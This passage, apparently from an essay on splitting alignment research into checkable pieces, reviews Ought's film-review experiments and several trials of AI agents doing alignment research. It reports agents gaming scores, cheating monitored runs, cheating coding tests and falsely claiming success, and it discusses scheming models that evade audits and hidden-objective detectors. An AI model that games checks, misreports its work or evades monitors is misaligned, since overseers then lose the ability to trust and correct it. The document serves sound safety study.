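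In eight of the nine cases, the judges also failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. In one of these, the argument about the film banned in China never showed that the reviewer liked the film because of its politics. The critic could reply only with quotations from the review, so they had no way to point out what the argument lacked. Ought proposed letting critics explain the problem in their own words but had not tested this.

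True claims failed for the opposite reason. A paragraph in one review described the people whom Ruth, a decent woman, puts up with: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a man in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole was favourable to the film, but no single sentence said much about its quality. Anyone using the paragraph to show that the reviewer liked the film would have had to cut it into quotations too weak to convince a judge. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the twelve failures. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight, so the failures were not all due to the method.

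Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their work on summarising books by giving the model summaries of earlier passages along with each new passage. But earlier summaries can't help with a detail that only becomes important later, such as a clue in a mystery novel.

### The larger trees that Ought did not build

Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence, and hoped that an argument five levels deep would settle more claims than one two levels deep. It seems never to have run that test. Ought later said that it had finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to building Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still lists factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches". In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei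 Dai later wrote that the results were not very conclusive and that he could find no follow-up.

Two years into its new work, Ought explained the problems with its earlier experiments. When an experiment failed, the staff often couldn't tell whether splitting had failed or whether they had picked an unsuitable task. Choosing between film reviews, exam questions and essays was about as hard as designing the method, and the findings "seemed brittle". Elicit, which by then helped people search scientific papers, gave the staff a more definite purpose. Ought gave an example of how such a tool might split the question "Was this a double-blind study?" until a model only had to say whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. That would be useful, but it would not test whether people can check a deep argument one step at a time.

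Larger trees would also have made the rule about weak steps much harder to satisfy. Trees at depth 2 averaged 4.2 steps, or a little over three sub-claims for each main claim. If every sub-claim split in the same way, a tree at depth 5 would have about 150 steps. If judges accepted each sound step with an independent probability of 99 per cent, a true claim would then pass only about 22 per cent of the time. Ought's judges were far less reliable than that, so Ought would have needed both better judging and a less strict rule.

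### Human studies since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the film-review experiment with deeper trees. The closest later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), recruited over 420 members of the public. In one part of the study, an AI model, GPT-5-mini, split questions into about nine pieces each and answered the pieces. It passed the pieces it was unsure of, about a fifth of the total, to people and then combined all the answers. The participants could see the full list of pieces, so the study limited what they had to do more than what they could see.

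Splitting raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that required searching and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by almost 42 points on difficult science questions. The gains came from a small set of questions on which the model had low confidence, roughly 10 to 30 from most sources. The 25-point gain is also weak evidence about human checking, because only 0.5 per cent of the pieces went to people. That improvement probably came mostly from the model working in steps.

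Splitting gave no gain on any of three sets of questions about detecting deception, which is the most relevant result for alignment. The model tended to write pieces about the topic of a conversation. If an AI in the conversation was giving gardening advice, for example, the pieces were questions about gardening. None was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so nobody checked that. People were not generally bad at this kind of task. On one of the three sets, a majority vote among people who read the questions whole was right 83 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the model.

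This is the same problem as the missing evidence in the film reviews, but it arises earlier. Ought's judges overlooked a gap in an argument that was in front of them. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the gap was in the list of pieces, so answering every piece correctly would not have fixed it. Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to preserve the question's purpose when it splits a conversation. That should help when people already know they are looking for deception, but it won't help them find an important question that nobody thought to ask.

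Other recent studies let judges see everything. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people had help from an AI model. They did no better overall when they were shown opposing arguments, or when the model guided their research, than when they simply consulted it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had better results when people judged criticisms of criticisms. The amount of material grows at each level, and its authors think the earlier criticisms gave people a useful framework for judging the later ones. If they are right, part of the benefit came from the kind of context that Ought withheld.

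### From film reviews to a successor

The relay gives some support for splitting off the well-defined leaves of an alignment tree. A programmer can handle a leaf such as "the scoring script counted the answers correctly" without knowing what the rest of the project is for, much as with the test for prime numbers. But the bug that survived 41 players shows that the programmer needs enough time, and that someone has to be assigned to check that particular piece.

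The film reviews are more relevant to the fuzzy leaves. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods of scalable oversight assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece. Ought's judges could not do this reliably for a few sentences of ordinary English about a film. Alignment researchers might disagree less, because they would have relevant training and could spend days on a step. But they would also face harder questions, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about Agent N+1. If they misjudge that, every safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong.

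Evidence scattered across many transcripts could also be a serious problem. Suppose Agent N+1 is slightly more careful whenever it suspects a test. Any one transcript might contain only an odd choice of words, which a checker would be right to ignore. One person reading several hundred transcripts might notice the pattern, but several hundred people reading one each would not. Agent N could also quote an excerpt that looks honest until someone reads the next page, much as the quotations about "kids" looked like evidence of teenagers.

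The approach might still work with AI workers even though it failed with volunteers. Trees that exhausted 22 people in two months might take AI workers an hour, and amplification relies on trained models to do most of the work. Using AI workers helps less in a procedure where people have to check the leaves themselves, because people would still be slow and still disagree.

Success on these tasks would not have settled much either. Ought chose claims that were close to the text, and someone who had read the whole review could supply the right answer. Project Euler confirmed answers automatically. Concluding from a set of test results that a successor is "not scheming" requires a much larger inference, and nobody has a known right answer to check it against.

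Researchers could test whether people can find mistakes when they see only one piece of an argument. They could collect papers on alignment experiments in which somebody later found a serious mistake, mix them with sound ones, and write out the argument of each paper as a tree of steps. One group would judge single steps, and another would read the whole papers. If the first group caught about as many of the mistakes as the second, people would have some reason to trust checkers who see only one piece. The test would still be easier than the real task, because it could include only mistakes that somebody had already found.

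## Giving the pieces to AI agents: trials in alignment research

Ought's volunteers were too slow for large trees, but AI agents can work on many pieces at once for days. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have begun to give them real alignment problems. So far the agents have done well when people had already decided how to score a solution, but much less well when the agents had to judge for themselves whether their work was good enough.

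### Ten failures, one at a time

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce bad behaviour in much smaller models. They gave each team of agents one of ten widely studied alignment failures to work on. For each failure, they held back a benchmark that the agents never saw, to test whether improvements carried over to new situations.

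| Failure | What the agents tried to reduce | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Users who push back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | A model that uses tools as an agent |
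| Power seeking | Covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Unseen games |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, what the model privately treats as false | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support | Checking whether summaries match their source |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
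| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Cases under a data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in a text game |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

A run began with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Another copy of the model checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules, such as those against training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

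Once a method had passed this check, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents posted their scores and code to a shared forum so they could build on each other's work. They had to finish each paper before seeing the score, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. People could read the papers too, although Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI researcher's mistakes to be harder to spot than a person's.

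### How several tests became one score

For each failure the agents tried to raise the model's results on three to five benchmarks. They knew what these tests were and how the untrained model had scored, but not the questions. The researchers first worked out how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each benchmark:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. They then combined the results for n benchmarks as a geometric mean:

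(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a method for reducing sycophancy raises the score on one benchmark from 0.50 to 0.90, on a second from 0.40 to 0.64, and on a third from 0.60 to 0.64. These invented results give c values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.032, and the overall score is its cube root, about 0.32. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.60, its c would have been zero and so would the overall score, whereas an ordinary average of the c values would still have been 0.40. The rule therefore stops an agent from getting a high overall score by doing very well on two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

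A method also had to pass a capability check, which tested general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at any of these, however much safer the model had become.

### What the agents achieved

For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers repeated selected methods on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the improvements persisted. The models also behaved better in almost all of the automated audits, which were the kind Leike described and used a tool called Petri.

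The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. On the benchmarks that the agents could optimise, their best method for deception achieved 82 per cent of the possible improvement, but their best for sycophancy achieved only 26 per cent. The original models were also small by current standards, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The capability check was fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check had too few questions to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't establish that capability is unchanged. Such drops matter for a plan that relies on AI systems to follow instructions.

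Higher scores also did not always mean better behaviour in the audits. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The last two scores are too close to show which method is safer. The researchers tested only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

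A monitor that read the records afterwards found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent, and the researchers excluded those runs. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported winning methods came from these runs. But the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

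### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also paid 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose training methods. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was unequal because the people wrote down an idea for the research team to implement, but could not see a score and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An idea scores zero if it fails on even one benchmark, even when one round of feedback would have revealed an easy fix.

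The agents' figure was also the highest score among about 150 methods, and the highest of many imperfect measurements is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

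They think it instead supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Cost favours this arrangement, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers were paid $150.

In another test, 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The researchers suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people. That may be true of choosing a method, but all 60 runs already had plenty of human guidance from the benchmarks and a scoring rule.

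### Did the parts come with their own criteria?

People decided which failures to study, which tests represented each failure, how to combine the scores and which side effects would disqualify a method. They inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before accepting a benchmark. The agents decided how to change the model, wrote the code, built the training data and learned from the results.

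The trial therefore provides little evidence about decomposition without a top-level criterion, because every part came with its own criterion. The researchers did not derive the ten parts from the instruction "make this model aligned". They picked well-studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show, and they did not claim that a model without these failures would be aligned. In the example tree, their work belongs with leaf B3, "the score passed a bar fixed beforehand". People still have to judge B4, "a high score on these tests reflects honesty".

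*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, published in August 2026, was less careful about this. It said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version dropped "reliably", added "well-characterized" and changed that sentence to contrast benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgment. The new sentence is more accurate because fallible people had chosen the benchmarks.

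In further experiments in the study, the results depended heavily on that choice. When the researchers gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, its winning method achieved 71 per cent of the possible improvement on that test, but 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent on two other tests of prompt injection. Someone who had only the first benchmark would have thought the problem was largely solved. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also achieved almost no average improvement on tests they had not optimised for.

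The choice of which side effects disqualify a result also matters. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, using audits to score ten kinds of bad behaviour together. The highest-scoring version scored 48.0 overall, against 21.6 for the eventual winner, and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. The researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests, a trick they had expected and written a check for in advance. Without that check, they would have chosen a less useful model and believed it was the best result.

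The same experiment gives some reassurance that fixing one part need not make another worse. Of the 340 versions that the researchers scored, 116 improved on all ten failures at once. On a second model, with 72 billion parameters, 141 of 227 did. This covers interactions only among the behaviours on the list, and the list was not settled. Only three of its names (deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty) match the ten failures in the main experiment, and it omits power seeking and reward hacking. Both lists are reasonable, but nobody has shown that either is complete.

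### Training a more capable model

One part of the study comes much closer to Agent N working on Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by a standard index (158 against 156). The early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods.

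In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best used roughly 2,400 examples and brought the model's audit score to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little data, though Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

Chen and colleagues warn that their finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment", because they reduced and measured only ten failures. A scheming model could do well on such a list if it recognised the audits. The researchers did reject versions that showed more awareness of being tested, but the AI model that judged the audits could look for signs of this only in the conversation, so it would miss a model that noticed the test and didn't say so. Anthropic adds in its summary that nobody tested whether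 the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in one saved version of a model. That version was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents trying to improve the model's results on those evaluations would have had no reason to work on this fault.

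Chen and colleagues recognise that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark. They propose training a model on the faults of earlier generations to predict which failures the next generation will show. This could help with faults that have precedents, but people would still have to decide whether the list of predicted failures was long enough.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

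In an earlier Anthropic trial, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that is central to alignment and can be scored numerically. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chat replies.

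The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(S − W) / (C − W).

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

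The researchers could calculate this score only because they had the correct answers, which they hid from the agents. People supervising a successor would not have such answers, so they would have to argue that an idea found this way also works on questions where they cannot calculate C.

The agents' ideas did not always carry over, even to problems with known answers. The best also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted it badly.

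Wen and colleagues also found that designing the score was harder than they had expected. They had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on, yet the agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, for instance, agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model altogether. Although the score was clearly defined, these tricks stopped it from measuring what the researchers wanted to know.

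The people in this trial also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. This made the search faster and the final score higher, because agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar methods. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), calls proposing directions the only meaningful role a human played in the research, but people also built the tasks and the score. In the later study, agents did equally well without human directions, which suggests that measures may be the more lasting human contribution. Wen and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

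### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that had no automatic score. Both came from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the characters, or personas, that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. The researchers who wrote the papers could judge the agents' results with unusual expertise.

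Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical problems it ran into. People had to fix one problem in the software that ran it. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled those of the original authors. Their judgment failed later, when experiments went badly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

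The agents' own AI reviewer gave them good criticism. It never accepted a draft, and its objections overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, as they needed to. Any method that improves work piece by piece faces this difficulty, because an agent can respond to every fault on a list without fixing the main one.

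The trial was small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had only six days to work on. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. When they repeated the second question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared, although that agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

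Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in the study by Chen and colleagues and failed here. The missing score may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways. An agent in the first study could succeed by beating an untrained model, and its team received about 150 scores as it worked. In the second, it had to produce one paper good enough for a top conference. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two groups of agents the same open question, having experts design a score for only one group, and having the same reviewers judge both groups' papers.

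### Later trials, and agents that write the tests

Most real research falls between these two trials, since agents join a project that people have already started. *ARE-bench* (2026), published in November, tests this situation with 75 tasks from researchers' own projects, including their unfinished files and failed attempts. It breaks the requirements into 1,173 yes-or-no items, about 16 per task. The best of seven models met every item on 66.2 per cent of tasks. If every task had 16 items and failures were independent, a model that met each item about 97 per cent of the time would fully complete about this share of tasks. Carrying out experiments was among the hardest stages for every model, so the engineering success that Kirgis and colleagues saw may not extend to someone else's disorganized workspace.

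Capabilities researchers divide the work in a similar way. In *Athanor* (2026), agents design and run experiments to improve a language model, while a human operator scores the result on tests hidden from the agents. For alignment, though, writing such tests is a large part of the problem.

Some researchers now have agents build benchmarks as well. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a person states in one sentence what a benchmark should target, and an agent writes the tasks, the reference solutions and the grading rules. The agent is supposed to make the tasks difficult, but it could cheat by making them impossible. Another AI model therefore judges whether the tasks are feasible and correct, and whether they measure what they should.

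This could save a lot of work when the request is precise, such as a request to test whether a model reports all of its failed experiments. If the one sentence were "test whether Agent N+1 is aligned", the agent would have to decide what counts as aligned, and another model would judge whether it had chosen the right criterion.

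## Judgments that may not split

Some of the failures in these trials had practical causes that more time and better agents might fix. Ought's players had only ten minutes each, and the agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues stopped exploring too soon. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more basic objection. He thinks people are bad at splitting up hard thinking, and that a plan built on splitting needs them to be good at it almost every time.

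### One exception can be enough

Wentworth made this argument in 2022 in what he called an uncharitable rant, and warned that his considered opinions are usually kinder. He accepts that some problems split well, as when a production line divides the work of making a product or a competitive market divides it among firms. But people who rely mainly on splitting to solve alignment have to keep splitting the parts into smaller parts. If they reach one part that nobody can split without missing something crucial, their answer to the whole problem may be wrong.

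In Hugh's tree of 781 questions, 156 people each had to split a question. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of splitting it soundly, the chance that all 156 splits were sound would be 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21 per cent. The 99 per cent is invented, and the 21 per cent is too low if some branches don't affect the conclusion, or if people notice a bad split and try another.

Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary work. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Both want a good contract, and people have had centuries to learn how best to combine what the two know. Wentworth still expects an owner who is also an expert on contracts to write a much better one than the pair would. He says he has seen the same at technology companies, where a product designer who can program does better than a designer and a programmer working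 together.

An engineer who shares his doubts described a project that involved lasers, chips and software. The engineer sketched the algorithms, read the laser specifications and worked out what the users needed, without being the best person for any of these jobs. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and only someone who understood both could see that. Ten people could design a more complex device than one could, but they constantly had to explain things to one another. The engineer thinks a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

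These examples are about doing work, and checking work may be easier. The owner and the lawyer could probably find many faults in a contract somebody else wrote. But they could still miss a clause that is legally sound and matches the owner's description, yet defeats the owner's purpose.

A part that nobody can split isn't always a problem. If a competent person can judge it whole in an afternoon, it can stay in the tree as a leaf. Wentworth's exception defeats the method only when the part has no sound split, is too hard to judge whole, and affects the conclusion.

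### Whether copies of one person would do better

Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, replied that failures of human organisations may not carry over to it, because economists' models usually trace waste in organisations to people with different interests, and copies of Hugh would all want the same thing. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still struggle to find out what the others know. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though hardly anyone was trying to take undue credit.

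Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about take-away food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took. Even though they trusted one another to report honestly, the payments saved a lot of negotiation, because nobody could easily tell how much an outing was worth to someone else.

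Wei Dai responded that a huge tree of copies has so much labour available that it can write long explanations. This answers the objection that explaining takes too much labour. It doesn't help when a worker needs most of the project in mind to answer one question, because that worker is no longer working on a small piece.

Wentworth does accept that copies of a model have one advantage over employees. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. He says that if the plan depends on this, researchers should already be testing such procedures on groups of people.

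Wentworth also worries about which messages reach the top. Suppose one copy deep in the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the copies above pass it on whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more of these messages, and the most persuasive ones travel furthest, even if every copy means well. He says he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments, which would give them a way to reject a persuasive mistake.

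The copies in the study by Chen and colleagues cooperated well, but they could use a score to see which ideas were better, so their success is weak evidence about questions that have no such score.

### One hard judgment, taken apart

Bowkis and colleagues' example of a fuzzy leaf is the question of how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to Agent N+1. This question is a narrower form of leaf C2 in the example tree.

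To make it concrete, imagine that researchers gave 20 test models a hidden objective and built a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector raised an alarm on 19 of the 20. It also raised an alarm on 2 per cent of ordinary models. It raises none on Agent N+1. How far does this result bear on Agent N+1? Someone could split the question into five:

1. Did the experiment give the results in the report?
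2. What does the detector respond to in the test models?
3. Would a hidden objective in Agent N+1 produce the same response?
4. Could Agent N+1 prevent the alarm?
5. How much should the absence of an alarm change people's estimate of the risk?

The first question splits well. Engineers can rerun the code, count the models and look for runs that the report left out. A small difficulty is that the 2 per cent figure depends on counting every alarm on an ordinary model as false, and nobody has established that ordinary models have no hidden objectives.

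The second takes more work, but researchers can test it. The detector might be responding to the special training that the test models received rather than to the objective. Researchers could give other models the same amount of special training on something harmless. If the detector flagged those models too, the original result would be weak evidence about hidden objectives. Splitting has clearly helped here, since a fairly easy experiment could settle a doubt that someone judging the whole question might have overlooked.

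The difficulty begins with the third question, as it did in the imagined debate about C2. Engineers can list the differences between the test models and Agent N+1, but the judge would still not know which ones matter. If Agent N+1 is ten times larger, researchers can try the detector on larger test models, but they have no such test for an objective that arose on its own.

They could create hidden objectives by ten different methods, build the detector using nine and test it on the tenth. If the detector worked whichever method they left out, they would have more reason to expect it to work on an objective that arose in some other way. But somebody would still have to judge whether the ten methods resemble what ordinary training might produce. Judging how far ten experiments bear on Agent N+1 is easier than judging how far one does, but it is the same kind of judgment.

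The fourth question concerns what *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who doped for years while passing drug tests. The problem is to tell whether an AI is safe or merely good at hiding its dangerous actions. Engineers can check one part of this by searching the training records for any reward that Agent N+1 received for not setting off the detector. Another part is whether Agent N+1 could avoid setting it off without such a reward. Researchers could ask test models to try, but these models are less capable than Agent N+1. People would still have to judge how far the results apply to Agent N+1, which is the question they started with.

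The fifth looks like arithmetic. Let t be the probability that the detector works as well on Agent N+1 as on the test models. Assume that otherwise a hidden objective makes no difference to the alarm. If Agent N+1 has a hidden objective, the chance of no alarm is

0.05t + 0.98(1 − t),

and if it has none, the chance is 0.98. The table shows what follows for someone who thought beforehand that a hidden objective was 10 per cent likely.

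| Chance that the detector carries over (t) | Chance of a hidden objective after no alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 per cent |
| 0.9 | 1.6 per cent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 per cent |
| 0 | 10 per cent |

The final figure depends mostly on t. If t is 0.5, even a detector that caught every test model would lower the figure only from 5.5 to 5.3 per cent. More test models of the same kind would give a better estimate of the 0.05 but would not help anyone choose t. Choosing t amounts to answering the original question with a number, since t depends on the answers to the third and fourth questions.

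The split was still worth making, because it exposed a possible fault in the detector, suggested two useful experiments and showed the team where its uncertainty lies. But Bowkis and colleagues require every part to be easier than the whole, and one part remains about as hard. Carlsmith gives an extreme example of this danger. He doubts that a giant team of online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody divided the task among them and AIs debated the points in front of them.

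Human approval of an answer does not show that it is correct either. Ten experts might all put t at 0.9 because they all read the same influential paper. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has corrected such mistakes well where people can easily test hypotheses, as in physics, and less well where they can't, as in psychology. They think most alignment research at a given moment could be wrong without researchers being able to tell.

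### Judgment inside the crisp parts

Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers who worked with Bowkis, argued in a reply to Leike that it wouldn't be enough for a team to give the few fuzzy leaves to its best people and let others check the rest. In his view, fuzzy judgment runs through all of research. An agent writing code decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. People can't feasibly check all of these decisions, and they can't tell from a list of tasks where the important ones are.

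Even leaf B2, "the scoring script counted the answers correctly", can contain such a decision. Suppose Agent N+1 gives a long, evasive answer to an awkward question. The script has to count this as honest, dishonest or neither. A programmer can confirm that the script follows its rule without considering whether the rule is good.

Leike agreed that research contains many fuzzy decisions but replied that most of them "don't matter that much". This is probably true, since few conclusions depend on, for example, how a chart is laid out. He also wrote on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and that people need research taste to evaluate it. He gave this as the reason for having Anthropic's automated researchers work on learning from a weaker supervisor. He said progress on that problem would let them work on fuzzier problems that people can supervise only weakly.

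If only a few decisions matter, agents could help find them by repeating an analysis with one decision changed at a time. People would then need to study only the changes that affect the result. With 60 decisions and one alternative for each, that would take 60 repeats. Testing every pair of changes would take another 1,770, which agents might still manage. But this works only for decisions that an agent can change before rerunning the analysis, so it would not reveal that the agent had chosen the wrong experiment.

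Pfau also worries that agents may develop good taste that nobody can explain. Experienced researchers often know which directions are promising but can't say why, and an agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week might acquire much more of this kind of knowledge. People would then have to either let it choose the direction of research for reasons they could not check, or overrule it and lose much of its value. Leike thinks this problem can wait. He says that an automated researcher of human ability needs to learn only what human researchers can already do, and that developers can collect examples from those researchers.

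### Why mistakes by AI may be harder to spot

People already overlook mistakes in each other's research. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, partly because developers train agents on human approval. This training reduces the kinds of mistakes that reviewers reliably notice much more than the kinds they miss.

Suppose there are 100 mistakes, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and each review catches 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. After one review, 8 obvious and 18 subtle mistakes remain. After a second, about 17 remain, 95 per cent of them subtle. The two reviews have removed about 83 mistakes, but a third review of the same kind would catch only about 14 per cent of what remains. Training would have a similar effect if it made each kind of mistake rarer in proportion to how often reviewers caught it.

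More reviewers would help if their mistakes were random. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about misaligned AI, argues that they are not, in a passage quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He says that people who rate an AI's work make regular and predictable errors, so a model trained on their ratings learns the errors as well. One could write a rating as

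rating = quality + undeserved appeal + random error.

Averaging the ratings of 100 raters typically reduces random error to a tenth of what it is with one. If the raters share the same weaknesses, averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from work seeming better than it is. An agent can therefore raise its rating as much by making its work more appealing as by making it better.

Agents may also make mistakes that people would not. Reviewers have learned from experience where a tired student or an ambitious colleague is likely to go wrong, but that may not help them with an agent. Such mistakes might be easy to correct once noticed, so a shared catalogue of them could help reviewers a lot.

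A catalogue would not help with arguments that people cannot follow. An agent might base its conclusion on a pattern across a huge amount of data, or on concepts that no person has. If it wrote a simpler argument for people, that might not be the argument it had relied on.

The amount of work makes these problems worse, because agents produce research quickly and reviewers under pressure to keep up are likely to miss more. Agents may also begin to design the measures that other agents try to score well on. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that used it.

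Current models already make serious mistakes, some of them blatant. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many of these failures fairly easily, so the figures do not show that AI mistakes are harder to spot than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which one team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with the help of agents. A fair comparison would also need a collection in which people had hidden the errors.

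### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith proposes postponing some hard judgments, namely the conceptual questions that worry him most, which resemble philosophy or predictions about the distant future. He calls a question conceptual if people cannot check the answer by experiment or formal proof, however much thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance in the usual sense, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions.

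He would automate testable alignment research first. The agents could then run many experiments on ways to judge the rest, such as debate, tools for reading a model's internal activity, and studies of how training carries over to new tasks. For instance, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it also improved on harder ones that they could still mark. If it did, they would have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to mark.

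A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this could fail even if the model was not scheming. A model that has learned to give good answers may look the same as one that has learned to give answers people like, at least on problems people can check. The two would differ only on the hardest problems, where nobody could tell. Bowkis and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a better one, but the training may not help if the existing tests don't measure honesty well.

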